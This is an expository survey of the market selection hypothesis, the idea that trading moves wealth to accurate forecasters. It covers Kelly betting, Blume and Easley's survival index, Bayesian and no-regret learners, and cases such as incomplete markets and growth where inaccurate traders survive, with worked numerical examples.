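# The market selection hypothesis: do markets make accurate forecasters rich?

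## The original claim and the special place of Kelly traders, 1950 to 1992

The market selection hypothesis is the claim that trading moves wealth to traders with accurate beliefs until their beliefs set prices. Someone who overestimates the chance of an event pays too much for assets that pay off when it happens, and over many trades loses money to people who judge the chance better. With less money to trade, the loser also has less influence on prices. Economists have mostly valued the idea as a defence of their models, which tend to assume that investors know the true probabilities of what they bet on. Few investors know them, but if trading takes wealth away from those who don't, the assumption could still give the right prices in the long run.

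By 1981, economists had relied on the market selection hypothesis for three decades, but no one had proved it. Blume and Easley (2008) recall in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* that they took up the question that year and later coined the name.

### From firms to traders

The market selection argument was first made about firms. Critics of the textbook theory complained that managers had neither the information nor the tools to maximise profits. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, made the more basic objection that "maximise profits" does not pick out an action under uncertainty, because every action has a spread of possible outcomes. If one choice has a higher average return and another a narrower spread, it is meaningless to ask which one maximises profits.

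Alchian proposed studying firms' results and ignoring their motives. Profitable firms survive and unprofitable ones disappear, whatever reasoning led to their results. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has gasoline stations. An economist who knows which road that is can say where the travellers will be a day later, although none of them planned a route.

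People who retold Alchian's account tended to leave out two parts of it. The first is that selection depends on relative performance, so the prize goes "to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf." The second is the role of luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, each pair playing until the winner of the first toss no longer leads. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. One can therefore infer little about skill from a long winning record without knowing how many people started.

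Stephen Enke argued in 1951 that competition would close the gap between "relatively fastest" and "fastest possible", at least in industries where firms really compete. Milton Friedman gave the argument its best-known form in 1953. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) quotes his statement that natural selection "helps to validate the hypothesis" of profit maximisation. He argued that a business that happens to act like a maximiser prospers and expands, while one that does not loses resources until only outside money keeps it going.

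Tjalling Koopmans objected in 1957 that if selection is the reason to believe in profit maximisation, then economists should model the selection itself and work out its results. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner did this in 1999 for firms with random earnings, and found that firms maximising the expected discounted value of their dividends fail in finite time with probability one. Such a firm pays out so much that a run of losses eventually bankrupts it, while more cautious payout rules give a firm some chance of surviving forever.

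In the 1960s, economists extended the selection argument from firms to traders. Eugene Fama argued in 1965 that sophisticated traders would notice when a stock rose above its intrinsic value and that, if there were enough of them, their trades could stop a bubble from forming. Paul Cootner had made the argument more directly in 1964: any group that forecast consistently better than average would "accumulate wealth and give their forecasts greater and greater weight", which would pull the price towards the true value. People often credit this version to Friedman too, but Blume and Easley (2006) call that incorrect in *The Market Organism*.

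Cootner's sentence leaves out bet size. A forecaster's gains depend on how much they stake as well as on how often they are right. Even a gambler who knows the odds perfectly will eventually go broke if they bet everything each time.

### How much to stake

The missing step came from communication engineering. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler with a noisy private wire that carries the results of baseball games before the public hears them. Suppose the wire is right 60% of the time and the gambler can bet at even money. Betting everything on each game maximises expected wealth, which grows by a factor of 1.2 per game and reaches 38 times the starting sum after 20 games. But the gambler ends up with nothing unless all 20 bets win, and the chance of that is about 1 in 27,000.

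Now let the gambler bet a fixed fraction f of current wealth. After W wins and L losses, wealth has grown by a factor of (1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L. By the law of large numbers, its growth rate per game settles at

0.6 log(1 + f) + 0.4 log(1 − f),

which is highest at f = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. With natural logarithms, as in everything that follows, that growth rate is 0.020, and a gambler who wins 60 games in 100 ends up with about 7.5 times the starting sum. Doubling the stake to 0.4 turns the growth rate slightly negative. Every single bet is still favourable, and yet the gambler's wealth shrinks towards zero.

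Kelly explained that he used the logarithm because logarithms add up over repeated bets and the law of large numbers applies to sums, not because of how much the gambler enjoys money. His rule fails if, for example, the gambler's wife allows him to bet one dollar a week but not to reinvest his winnings. He should then bet the dollar wherever the expected return is highest. The special place of the logarithm therefore depends on reinvestment, which also makes wealth accumulate in Cootner's story.

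When there are several possible outcomes and the house takes no cut, a gambler following the rule divides all their wealth among the outcomes in proportion to each outcome's probability and ignores the posted odds. Because bets on opposite outcomes cancel, spreading money over all of them amounts to holding some back. A Kelly trader follows this rule using their own beliefs about the probabilities, and so maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth according to those beliefs.

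Kelly had compared his gambler only with others who bet in fixed proportions. In *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961), Breiman allowed rivals to use any strategy, including ones that react to past results. He proved that the ratio of the rival's fortune to the Kelly gambler's converges to a limit whose expected value is at most one. If the rival never goes bankrupt and does not come close to Kelly betting over time, the limit is zero. In favourable games, the Kelly strategy's expected time to reach a distant target is also asymptotically at least as short as any other strategy's.

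These results concern the long run. A gambler who has a fixed number of plays left and wants to reach a particular sum can do better with other strategies. Breiman worked out some of these for coin tossing, though he judged Kelly betting a good approximation in that case too.

### Two traders who are both wrong

Unlike Kelly's gambler, who faced odds that somebody else had set, traders in a market set the odds for each other. The simplest asset for studying this is the Arrow security, which pays one unit if a named state of the world occurs and nothing otherwise. A market is complete when it has enough assets for traders to bet on or insure against every possible state. For a yes-or-no event, two Arrow securities are enough, one for each outcome. Holding both pays one unit for certain, so their prices add up to one if there is no interest.

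Blume and Easley show that if total wealth does not vary with the outcome and all traders share one belief, the price of the "yes" security equals the probability they assign to "yes". The correct price is then the true probability.

*Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, by Kets, Pennock and colleagues, studies a repeated market in which one trader believes that an event has probability 0.3 and another believes 0.8. The true probability is 0.6 in every round, and neither trader ever changes their belief. Suppose both are Kelly traders and each starts with half of the total wealth, a wealth share of 0.5.

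The 0.3 trader puts 0.3 of their wealth on the event and the 0.8 trader puts 0.8 of theirs. Each has half the total wealth, so together they spend 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55 of it on the "yes" security. If the event happens, the holders of that security collect all the wealth, so there must be one "yes" security for each unit of wealth, and each costs 0.55. With Kelly traders, the price is always the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth share.

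In net terms the 0.8 trader stakes (0.8 − 0.55)/(1 − 0.55), or about 56% of their wealth, on the event, and the 0.3 trader stakes (0.55 − 0.3)/0.55, or about 45%, against it. These are large bets. After one round the market looks quite different:

| | Wealth share of the 0.3 trader | Wealth share of the 0.8 trader | Price at these shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.550 |
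| If the event occurs | 0.273 | 0.727 | 0.664 |
| If it does not occur | 0.778 | 0.222 | 0.411 |

A trader's new share of wealth is their old share times the probability they gave to what happened, divided by the price of what happened. The trader who gave the event a probability of 0.8 starts with a share of 0.5, which becomes 0.5 × 0.8/0.55 = 0.727 if the event happens and 0.5 × 0.2/0.45 = 0.222 if it doesn't.

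This is Bayes' rule. Suppose a statistician knows that a coin lands heads with probability either 0.3 or 0.8 and initially gives each hypothesis a probability of one half. The statistician's forecast of heads is then 0.55. If the first toss lands heads, the probability of the 0.8 hypothesis rises to 0.727, and if it lands tails, that probability falls to 0.222. Wealth shares correspond to the statistician's probabilities, and the price corresponds to the forecast. Blume and Easley therefore call the market "a Bayesian learner", although no one in the market has learned anything. Norman connects the same kind of dynamics to evolutionary game theory. With logarithmic utility, consumption shares follow the replicator equation, in which a type's share grows when it does better than the population average.

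The parallel also implies the long-run outcome. A Bayesian who considers only two hypotheses, both false, becomes more and more certain of the less false one.

"Less false" has an exact meaning here. The relative entropy of a belief is the average, over outcomes and weighted by their true probabilities, of the logarithm of the true probability divided by the believed one. It is zero only when the belief is correct. For the two traders it comes to

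- 0.6 log(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.7) = 0.192 for the 0.3 trader
- 0.6 log(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.2) = 0.105 for the 0.8 trader

Prices cancel out of the ratio of the 0.8 trader's wealth to the 0.3 trader's. The logarithm of this ratio rises by log(0.8/0.3) = 0.981 when the event occurs and falls by log(0.7/0.2) = 1.253 when it does not. With a true probability of 0.6, the average change is a rise of 0.087 a round, which equals the difference between the two traders' relative entropies. Over many rounds this average rise outweighs the noise, so the 0.8 trader's share of wealth tends to one with probability one. Kets and colleagues prove the same for any number of Kelly traders, as long as one of them has a strictly lower relative entropy than the rest.

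The 0.8 trader's advantage takes a while to show, though, because the steps up and down are more than ten times the size of the drift. After 100 rounds, the 0.8 trader is ahead only if the event has occurred at least 57 times, and there is about a 24% chance that it has not. After 1,000 rounds, the chance of being behind is about half of one percent. Alchian's warning about luck therefore applies even when the rules never change and one trader is certain to be better.

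Relative entropy also differs from plain distance. If the true probability were 0.555, the 0.8 trader would be slightly nearer to it than the 0.3 trader, but would still lose everything. The 0.8 trader does better only when the true probability exceeds about 0.561, which is above the midpoint of 0.55, because Kelly traders with extreme beliefs lose heavily when the outcome they thought unlikely happens.

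The change in the price is less favorable to the hypothesis. The price starts at 0.55 (an error of 0.05) and ends at 0.8 (an error of 0.20). Measured by relative entropy, the error grows about twentyfold. Blume and Easley distinguish between a market that balances beliefs, so that errors in opposite directions offset each other, and one that selects among them. The early price was close to the truth because it balanced two inaccurate beliefs, and selection removed one of them.

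Selection does not always make prices worse. The starting price was good only because the wealth happened to be evenly split. If the 0.3 trader had begun with 90% of it, the price would have started at 0.35, and the move to 0.8 would have been a small improvement. And if the market contains a third Kelly trader who believes 0.6, that trader ends up with all the wealth and the price converges to the truth, however little money they had at first. If the correct trader started with a thousandth of total wealth and the other two split the rest equally, the correct trader would need about 60 rounds on average to match the 0.8 trader's wealth.

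So selection among Kelly traders makes the price as accurate as the best belief in the market, but no more accurate. This result depends on traders staking the full Kelly amounts. Kets and colleagues find that both traders can survive when they stake only a small fixed fraction of those amounts.

### Selection among arbitrary rules

Real traders need not be Kelly traders, or follow any coherent plan. To allow for this, Blume and Easley's first major paper on the subject, *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992), describes each trader by two rules, which can depend on the history of past states in any way. A saving rule sets the fraction of wealth the trader invests instead of consuming, and a portfolio rule sets how the trader divides that investment among Arrow securities. The rules can come from maximising a utility function but need not, because only the trader's behaviour matters, as with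 Alchian's firms.

In their later account of the theorem, Blume and Easley explain that the market selects for the expected growth rate of wealth share. If one trader's rule has the highest growth rate whatever happens, that trader ends up with all the wealth, and prices become what they would be if nobody else were trading. A trader has the highest possible growth rate if they save at least as large a fraction of their wealth as anyone else and divide their savings among the states in proportion to the true probabilities. So if all traders save at the same rate, the Kelly trader with correct beliefs ends up with all the wealth.

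The condition on saving matters. Suppose the 0.3 trader from the example reinvests 99% of wealth each round and the 0.8 trader only 90%. Saving more raises the 0.3 trader's growth rate of log wealth, relative to the 0.8 trader's, by log(0.99/0.90) = 0.095 a round, which exceeds the 0.087 that the 0.8 trader gains from the better belief. The less accurate trader's share of wealth therefore approaches one, and the price approaches 0.3.

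Later research extended the result to assets more complicated than Arrow securities. Rabah Amir, Igor Evstigneev and their co-authors showed in 2005 that a trader who splits wealth among assets in proportion to their expected relative payoffs drives out traders with other simple rules, unless one of those rivals ends up holding the market. Their result assumes that everyone reinvests at the same rate.

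The part of the 1992 paper that did most damage to the old argument concerns traders who are rational and correct but are not Kelly traders. They can lose to traders who are wrong. Fixed even odds are enough to see why. Take a trader who correctly believes that the event has probability 0.6 and whose relative risk aversion is 2. Relative risk aversion measures how fast the value of extra money falls as a trader gets richer, and for a Kelly trader it is 1. Using the formula for the best portfolio that Blume and Easley give, this trader puts

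√0.6 / (√0.6 + √0.4) ≈ 0.55

of their savings on the event and the other 0.45 against it. The net stake is about 10% of savings, half of what a Kelly trader with the same belief would choose. A Kelly trader who believed 0.55 would hold the same portfolio, and nobody watching the two could tell them apart. Their wealth grows at the same rate too.

A Kelly trader who wrongly believes the probability is 0.58 still outgrows this cautious trader if both save the same fraction of their wealth. Growth then depends only on the portfolio, and putting 0.58 of savings on the event is closer to the ideal 0.6 than putting 0.55 on it. The Kelly trader's log wealth relative to the cautious trader's rises by about 0.004 a round on average, so if the two start level, the Kelly trader typically has some 64 times as much after 1,000 rounds. A trader with the correct belief can also fall behind by being too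 bold. With a relative risk aversion of one half, such a trader puts 0.69 of savings on the event, and before consumption their log wealth grows by only 0.001 a round, against 0.019 for the 0.58 trader.

The cautious trader is rational, since they know the odds and take exactly as much risk as they want, but their share of the market still shrinks. Friedman's version of the argument needed selection to favour rational behaviour, but when saving rates are equal, it favours whoever behaves most like a Kelly trader with correct beliefs, rational or not. This result depends heavily on equal saving rates, because attitudes to risk do not affect survival when traders in a complete market with bounded total wealth also choose how much to save.

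## Accurate beliefs decide survival in complete markets, 2000 to 2025

The 1992 theorem takes traders' saving rules as given. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let traders choose how much to save as well as what to buy, and the results mostly supported Cootner's old claim. Among traders who share a discount factor, those who predict accurately end up with the wealth. (A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a trader values consumption next period relative to consumption now.) The others vanish, meaning that their consumption tends to zero, and prices approach what they would be if everybody knew the true probabilities. Sandroni also covered markets in which nobody ever predicts accurately. Beker's lecture slides, *Asset Prices, Market Selection and Belief Heterogeneity*, note that the ranking of traders then depends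 on how close each trader's beliefs are to the truth.

Sandroni studied a "Lucas tree" economy, where all consumption comes from the dividends of a fixed stock of assets, like fruit from trees. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to any Pareto-optimal allocation, meaning any division of consumption that can't be changed to make one trader better off without making another worse off. Equilibria in complete markets are always Pareto optimal.

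Blume and Easley's economy has a finite number of traders who live forever. Each receives some of a single consumption good every period, and the total stays between a fixed floor and ceiling. Traders maximise expected discounted utility according to their own beliefs, which may be wrong, and they trade Arrow securities every period. This is equivalent to signing contracts at the start for every possible future, as long as traders foresee each security's price after any sequence of outcomes. Those prices depend on how wealth is distributed, so traders would have to observe or infer the distribution. Blume and Easley admit that this is "a bit of a stretch."

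Blume and Easley explain the intuition behind the theorem in their dictionary entry. A trader who is sure that an event has probability 0.8 in every round is certain that it will happen in 80% of rounds in the long run, and regards a future in which it happens in 60% of them as impossible. So they will sell all their consumption in the 60% futures to get more in the 80% futures. A trader who believes the probability is 0.6 takes the other side of the deal. If 0.6 is correct, the event happens in 60% of rounds in the long run, and the first trader has already sold all their consumption in that future.

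### The survival index

The proof compares two traders, A and B. Let h be a history, meaning the full record of outcomes over the first t rounds, and let P(h) be the probability that a trader gives it at the start. For that trader, the prospect of a little more consumption after h is worth

β^t × P(h) × u′(c)

per unit, where β is the discount factor and u′(c) is marginal utility, the value of a little extra consumption to someone already consuming c. The trader buys consumption in h until this value equals its price times a constant that depends on how rich the trader is. Both traders face the same price, so dividing A's equation by B's removes it:

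u_A′(c_A) / u_B′(c_B) = K × (β_B/β_A)^t × P_B(h)/P_A(h),

where K is a constant. Now take logarithms and divide by t. The term with K shrinks to zero. Suppose the rounds are independent, with fixed true probabilities, and each trader has a fixed belief about them. By the law of large numbers, (1/t) log(P_B/P_A) then converges to I_A − I_B, where I is the relative entropy of a trader's beliefs. Altogether,

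(1/t) log(u_A′/u_B′) → (log β_B − I_B) − (log β_A − I_A).

Each bracket is a trader's survival index: the log of the discount factor minus the relative entropy of the trader's beliefs.

If B has the higher index, the ratio of A's marginal utility to B's grows without limit. B can never consume more than the economy's total, so B's marginal utility cannot fall to zero. A's marginal utility must therefore go to infinity, which happens only if A's consumption goes to zero. Any trader whose index is below the market's highest vanishes with probability one.

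The price cancels because, in a complete market, both traders face the same price for consumption after each history. The equation also requires marginal utility to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero, so that each trader buys at least a little consumption in every history. The ceiling on total resources keeps B's marginal utility away from zero, and the floor on total resources ensures that a trader whose consumption tends to zero also has a share of the total that tends to zero. Assuming independence between rounds only simplifies the formula. If the probabilities depend on the previous state, the index uses relative entropy averaged over states, weighted by how often each occurs.

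When total resources are constant and one trader has the highest index, interest-adjusted prices converge to that trader's beliefs, even if those beliefs are wrong.

### Why attitudes to risk drop out

The shape of a trader's utility function affects how much the trader consumes at a given marginal utility, but not whether marginal utility goes to infinity. That is enough to prove the result, which is still surprising after the 1992 result, in which a cautious trader with correct beliefs lost to a less accurate Kelly trader. The two results differ because caution now affects saving as well as portfolios.

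Fixed even odds show how this works. Consider a trader with relative risk aversion g who believes the event has probability q. Using the optimal saving and portfolio rules that Blume and Easley derive, the fraction of total wealth that this trader puts on the event is

saving rate × portfolio share = 2^((1−g)/g) × β^(1/g) × q^(1/g).

The trader's belief q affects the fraction of wealth placed on the event only through q^(1/g), and the fraction placed against it is the same expression with 1 − q in place of q. Each round therefore multiplies the trader's wealth by (2βq)^(1/g) if the event happens and by (2β(1 − q))^(1/g) if it doesn't. For two traders with the same β and g, the log of the wealth ratio changes on average by the difference in their relative entropies, divided by g, so the more accurate trader grows richer relative to the other for any value of g.

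To see the two effects separately, let g be 2, the discount factor 0.95 and the true probability 0.6. As in the earlier example, a correct trader puts 55% of savings on the event. An overconfident trader who believes the probability is 0.692 puts 60% on it, as a Kelly trader with correct beliefs would. If both saved at the same rate, the overconfident trader's log wealth would grow about 0.005 a round faster than the correct trader's. But the overconfident trader overestimates how good the odds are and, expecting to be rich, consumes more. The overconfident trader saves 95.6% of wealth each round, and the correct trader saves 97.0%. This difference in saving adds 0.0145 a round to the correct trader's relative growth, so overall the correct trader's log wealth grows about 0.0095 a round faster.

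When g is below 1, overconfident traders save more than traders with correct beliefs, but they also stake far too much, which offsets the extra saving. *Survival in Speculative Markets* (Dindo, 2019) traces this offset to expected utility, in which a single parameter controls both a trader's willingness to take risks and their willingness to move consumption over time. The offset can fail under preferences that separate the two.

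Accuracy determines who survives, but attitudes to risk still affect how quickly the other traders vanish, so the least accurate don't always vanish fastest. *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs* (Massari, 2017) gives an example with a true probability of 0.5. One trader believes it is 0.6 and has a relative risk aversion of 1, while another believes it is 0.7 and has a relative risk aversion of 5. If they are alone in the market, the 0.7 trader vanishes. If a trader with the correct belief joins them, both vanish, but the 0.6 trader shrinks faster, at a rate of 0.020 a round against 0.017 for the 0.7 trader.

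### Patience can beat accuracy

The survival index treats patience and accuracy as interchangeable. Suppose the true probability is 0.6. One trader knows this and has a discount factor of 0.95, while another believes 0.7 and has a discount factor of 0.98. Their indices are

- log 0.95 − 0 = −0.051 for the correct trader
- log 0.98 − 0.023 = −0.043 for the 0.7 trader

As in the 1992 theorem, saving more can outweigh betting better. Suppose both traders have logarithmic utility, and the correct one consumes 5% of their wealth each round while the other consumes only 2%. The correct trader's share of wealth shrinks toward zero, and the price converges to the other trader's belief of 0.7. The more patient trader could believe anything from 0.48 to 0.71 and still win. The correct trader isn't making a mistake, since they prefer to consume early.

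Differences in patience matter less when people trade more often, because relative entropy adds up with each bet while impatience depends on calendar time. If 0.95 and 0.98 are yearly discount factors and the traders bet on 250 days a year, the more patient trader's advantage is only 0.00012 a round, so they win only if their belief is within about 0.8 percentage points of the truth. Differences in patience can therefore distort prices badly when people make one large bet a year, but hardly at all when they make many bets a day.

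### Selection among learners

So far, each trader has held a fixed belief. The same equation covers traders who learn, because multiplying a trader's successive forecasts gives the probability the trader assigned to the whole history.

A Bayesian trader who has a finite list of hypotheses, and initially gives the correct one a probability of one tenth, will give any history at least a tenth of its true probability. If the trader has logarithmic utility and competes with an equally patient rival who knew the truth from the start, the ratio of the trader's wealth to the rival's can never fall below a tenth of its starting value, so the trader survives.

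Most learners have to estimate continuous parameters rather than pick the exact truth from a short list. Blume and Easley use a standard result from statistics: under regularity conditions, the log of the probability that a Bayesian with d unknown parameters assigns to the history up to date t falls behind the log of its true probability by about (d/2) log t. For example, two traders might bet on repeated rolls of a loaded die. The first correctly assumes that the numbers 1 to 5 are equally likely and estimates only the probability of a six, so d = 1. The second estimates all the probabilities, so d = 5. The gap between their log probabilities grows as about 2 log t, so with logarithmic utility the first trader's wealth relative to the second's grows roughly as t². The second trader's share of wealth therefore shrinks to zero, even though both traders learn the truth.

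The survival index does not capture this, because (log t)/t tends to zero and both traders have the same long-run average. Selection between them also has little effect on prices, since both traders' beliefs converge to the true probabilities and so does the price. It mainly determines who gets the money.

The trader with fewer parameters wins only if the simplifying assumption is true. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, study how much this matters by putting Bayesians in a market with no-regret learners, which are algorithms from computer science that assume nothing about how outcomes arise. They measure each trader's shortfall, which is the log wealth of the best fixed portfolio chosen in hindsight minus the trader's own log wealth. A no-regret learner's average shortfall per round goes to zero whatever happens. The best algorithms guarantee a total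 shortfall of at most order log T after T rounds.

In their model, traders reinvest everything and the true probabilities stay fixed. The log of two traders' wealth ratio then equals the difference between their shortfalls, plus a constant for their starting wealth. A trader therefore survives if and only if their shortfall never exceeds any rival's by more than some fixed amount. This definition of survival is stricter than Blume and Easley's, because it requires a trader's wealth share to stay above some positive level. Even a trader whose shortfall is of order log T fails to survive if a rival's is a smaller multiple of log T.

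| Trader | Expected shortfall after T rounds | Against a rival who knows the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true probabilities | Bounded | Survives |
| Bayesian, finite list including the truth | Bounded | Survives |
| Bayesian estimating d parameters | About (d/2) log T | Vanishes |
| Bayesian, finite list without the truth | Proportional to T | Vanishes |

A Bayesian whose finite list of hypotheses includes the truth thus drives out any learner whose shortfall keeps growing. If the list omits the truth, the Bayesian vanishes against any no-regret learner, however close the nearest hypothesis is to the truth. Small random errors in updating are just as harmful, even if they average zero. Easley and colleagues prove that a Bayesian who randomly gives new evidence slightly too much or too little weight never settles on the correct hypothesis.

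Bayesian and no-regret traders differ less than their names suggest. One standard no-regret algorithm invests exactly like a Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior over all possible probabilities. The difference that matters is therefore largely how many hypotheses a trader considers, and traders who consider few can stay ahead for a long time even when they are wrong. A trader who always believes a probability is 0.61 when it is really 0.6 loses only 0.0002 a round in expected log wealth, relative to a trader who knows the true probability. On average, the mistaken trader would stay ahead of a Bayesian with a uniform prior for about 20,000 rounds.

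Real probabilities also change. A Bayesian who is nearly certain of one hypothesis takes a long time to abandon it. Easley and colleagues show that a single change can produce a shortfall proportional to T, relative to a trader who knew about the change in advance. They suggest adding 1/t² to the weight of every hypothesis after each round t, then rescaling the weights. With high probability, this keeps the shortfall bounded if nothing changes, and of order log T if the number of changes is fixed.

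### When several traders tie

A trader below the top index vanishes, but a trader with the top index need not survive, and prices need not settle down. Suppose the true probability is 0.5 and two equally patient Kelly traders believe 1/3 and 2/3, so they are equally wrong. The 2/3 trader's wealth relative to the other's doubles each time the event happens and halves each time it doesn't. The log of this wealth ratio is a random walk with no drift, so it repeatedly moves arbitrarily far in both directions. Each trader holds nearly all the wealth at some times and nearly none at others, forever, and the price keeps moving between 1/3 and 2/3.

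The average of the two beliefs is exactly right, but the price is seldom near it. If the traders start with equal wealth, there is only about a 6% chance that both hold more than 1% of the total after 10,000 rounds. Exact ties are a coincidence, but near-ties behave much like them for a long time. If the second trader believed 0.66 instead of 2/3, they would win eventually, but it would take about 19,000 rounds for their average gain to equal one standard deviation of the noise.

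Massari adds a third trader to this market who copies the beliefs of whichever of the other two is richer, and assigns each outcome a probability of 1/2 when they are tied. Whenever one of the two pulls ahead from a tie, that trader had put 2/3 on the outcome that occurred and the copycat only 1/2, so the copycat's wealth relative to the leader's falls by a quarter. The copycat never recovers this loss, because it then bets just as the leader does until the next tie. The ties keep recurring forever, and after ten of them the copycat's relative wealth is down to about 6% of what it was.

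The copycat vanishes, but comparing traders in pairs doesn't reveal this, because the copycat is repeatedly richer than whichever of the other two is behind. One of the tests in Blume and Easley's 2006 paper even identifies the copycat as the winner, because the test adds up each trader's expected error in each round, and the copycat is never less accurate than the others and is more accurate at every tie. Massari (2013), in *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, had already found cases where the test fails.

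The 2017 paper replaces pairwise comparisons with a necessary and sufficient condition. When discount factors are equal, a trader vanishes exactly when the probability they gave to the actual history becomes negligible compared with the average of all the traders' probabilities for it. The proof shows that, apart from discounting, the price of consumption after any history stays within constant factors of that average, whatever the traders' utility functions. A market therefore behaves approximately like a Bayesian learner even when its traders are not Kelly traders.

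Traders with different discount factors can also tie. A trader with the correct belief of 0.5 has the same index as the 1/3 and 2/3 traders if its discount factor is about 6% lower than theirs. This trader has a noticeable share of wealth only when the random walk is near zero. With two possible outcomes, the walk returns there infinitely often, though in a shrinking fraction of rounds, so the correct trader survives. But the walk has one dimension fewer than the number of outcomes, and in three or more dimensions a random walk eventually leaves the area around its starting point and never returns. So with four or more outcomes, as Blume and Easley show, a trader with the top index vanishes if the beliefs of the other top-index traders surround theirs on all sides. After some point, the price may then never come close to the true probabilities again, even though a trader who knew them had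 the top index.

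## Economies in which inaccurate traders survive, 1990 to 2020

Ten years before Sandroni's theorem, J. Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann argued that traders with mistaken beliefs, whom they called noise traders, could prosper indefinitely. Albert Kyle had introduced the term in print in 1985 for uninformed people who trade at random, and Fischer Black had used it in 1986 for people who trade on signals that carry no information.

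In De Long and colleagues' 1990 model, noise traders distort prices and can earn higher expected returns than rational traders because they hold more risk. But the model fixes the number of noise traders regardless of what they earn, so it cannot show whether they survive. De Long and colleagues addressed that question in 1991 with a model in which traders accumulate wealth at prices that do not depend on who is trading. Noise traders underestimate the risks specific to each asset, so they take too much risk. Most of them fall behind, but De Long and colleagues argued that a lucky few would get rich fast enough to raise the group's share of wealth.

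Blume and Easley reply that expected return does not decide survival, as Breiman's work on betting had already shown, and that the 1991 argument takes two limits in the wrong order. In their counterexample, each trader bets on their own coin at even odds. Suppose every coin lands heads with probability 0.6. Half of the traders know this, while the other half, the noise traders, believe the probability is 0.8. All have logarithmic utility. If we ignore consumption, which takes the same fraction of everyone's wealth, an informed trader's expected wealth grows by a factor of 1.04 a round and a noise trader's by 1.12. Yet the noise trader's log wealth falls by 0.085 a round on average, while the informed trader's rises by 0.020.

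After 100 rounds, the mean wealth of an infinitely large group of noise traders would be about 1,650 times that of the informed group, but the typical noise trader would have about 1/35,000 of the typical informed trader's wealth. The mean is so high because of the roughly one in 80 million noise traders who win around 86 of their 100 bets. After 200 rounds, fewer than one in a hundred trillion would have the luck required, so any fixed population, however large, will eventually have no one that lucky. De Long and colleagues let the number of traders go to infinity first and time second. If the number of traders stays fixed while time goes to infinity, the noise traders' share of wealth goes to zero.

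### Missing markets

Blume and Easley think people had overlooked a simpler argument for why noise traders can survive. If markets are incomplete, accurate traders may have no way to bet against them.

In their example, two traders buy a single asset from a third. The asset always returns 2 for each unit invested. One buyer knows this, and the other is certain that the return will be 3. Both have a discount factor of about 0.35 and a relative risk aversion of one half, which makes people save more when they expect a higher return. The correct buyer saves a quarter of their wealth each period and the optimist saves three eighths. Since both actually earn 2, the correct buyer's wealth shrinks by half each period (2 × 1/4 = 1/2) and the optimist's by only a quarter (2 × 3/8 = 3/4). At date t, the correct buyer's share of the two buyers' wealth is

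1/(1 + (3/2)^(t−1)),

which is one half at date 1 and less than 3% by date 10.

The optimist wins by oversaving, which happens only with some utility functions. With logarithmic utility, both buyers would save the same fraction of their wealth and neither would gain on the other. With a relative risk aversion above 1, the optimist would save less than the correct buyer, and a pessimist would win instead. Blume and Easley explain that optimists may also push an asset's price so high that accurate traders rationally prefer to consume now, and so lose their place in the market.

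The correct buyer knows that the optimist is wrong but can only choose how much of the same asset to hold. If there were also an Arrow security that paid only when the return was 3, the correct buyer could sell it to the optimist and never have to pay out. But in this bare version, each trader is certain of something the other considers impossible, so they would want to trade without limit and no equilibrium would exist. Blume and Easley's 2006 paper has a fuller version in which the traders' beliefs overlap. In that version, the extra security completes the market, the survival index applies, and the optimist vanishes.

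The example is contrived, as Blume and Easley admit, but Coury and Sciubba (2009), in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, show that the problem is general. With fewer assets than states, traders with different beliefs can make exactly the same choices. Suppose there are three equally likely states and only two assets: a safe bond, and a stock that pays 0, 1 or 2. A trader who knows these probabilities and has the same income in every state will hold no stock if its price, measured in bonds, equals its expected payoff of 1. A trader with the same income who gives the states probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 also expects a payoff of 1 and also holds no stock. The second trader's belief is far from the truth, with a relative entropy of 0.51, and would quickly ruin the trader in a complete market. Here the trader loses nothing by it, because the two assets provide no way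 to bet on the middle state alone.

This sort of mistake does not affect prices, but Coury and Sciubba also construct economies in which the survivor's mistake does. They start with two traders, one with correct beliefs, who have no reason to trade with each other. They then make the other trader more impatient and give her wrong beliefs that exactly offset the impatience. For example, she might exaggerate the chance of being poor later, which makes her want to save. She survives despite being less patient and less accurate than the other trader, and prices would change if she learned the truth. Pablo Beker and Subir Chattopadhyay found in 2006 that even a patient trader with correct beliefs can vanish in a market with only money and one risky asset.

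### Growing economies

Complete markets are not enough either if total resources grow without limit, because the proof behind the survival index needs a ceiling on them. Blume and Easley's 2008 chapter works out the case in which total resources grow at a steady rate G and each trader has constant relative risk aversion g. The survival index becomes

log β − I + (1 − g)G,

where only the last term is new.

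Suppose that total resources grow by 2% a round and the true probability of an event is 0.6. One trader knows this probability and has a g of 3. Another, equally patient, believes it is 0.7 and has a g of 1. Growth lowers the correct trader's index by 0.04 relative to the other's, and accuracy raises it by only 0.023, so the trader who believes 0.7 ends up with all the consumption and the price converges to 0.7. Growth has this effect because a person with a high g dislikes uneven consumption and, expecting to be richer later, spends more today. In a shrinking economy, a higher g is an advantage. Blume and Easley note that g would have the same effect if the future were certain, so calling it "risk aversion" is misleading here.

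If all traders have the same constant g, the growth term is the same for everyone, so accuracy again determines who survives. In *Market Selection*, Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009) study the more general case of two traders who share a utility function and differ only in their beliefs. They prove that the less accurate trader vanishes if either total resources or relative risk aversion stays within bounds. If neither does, the less accurate trader can survive.

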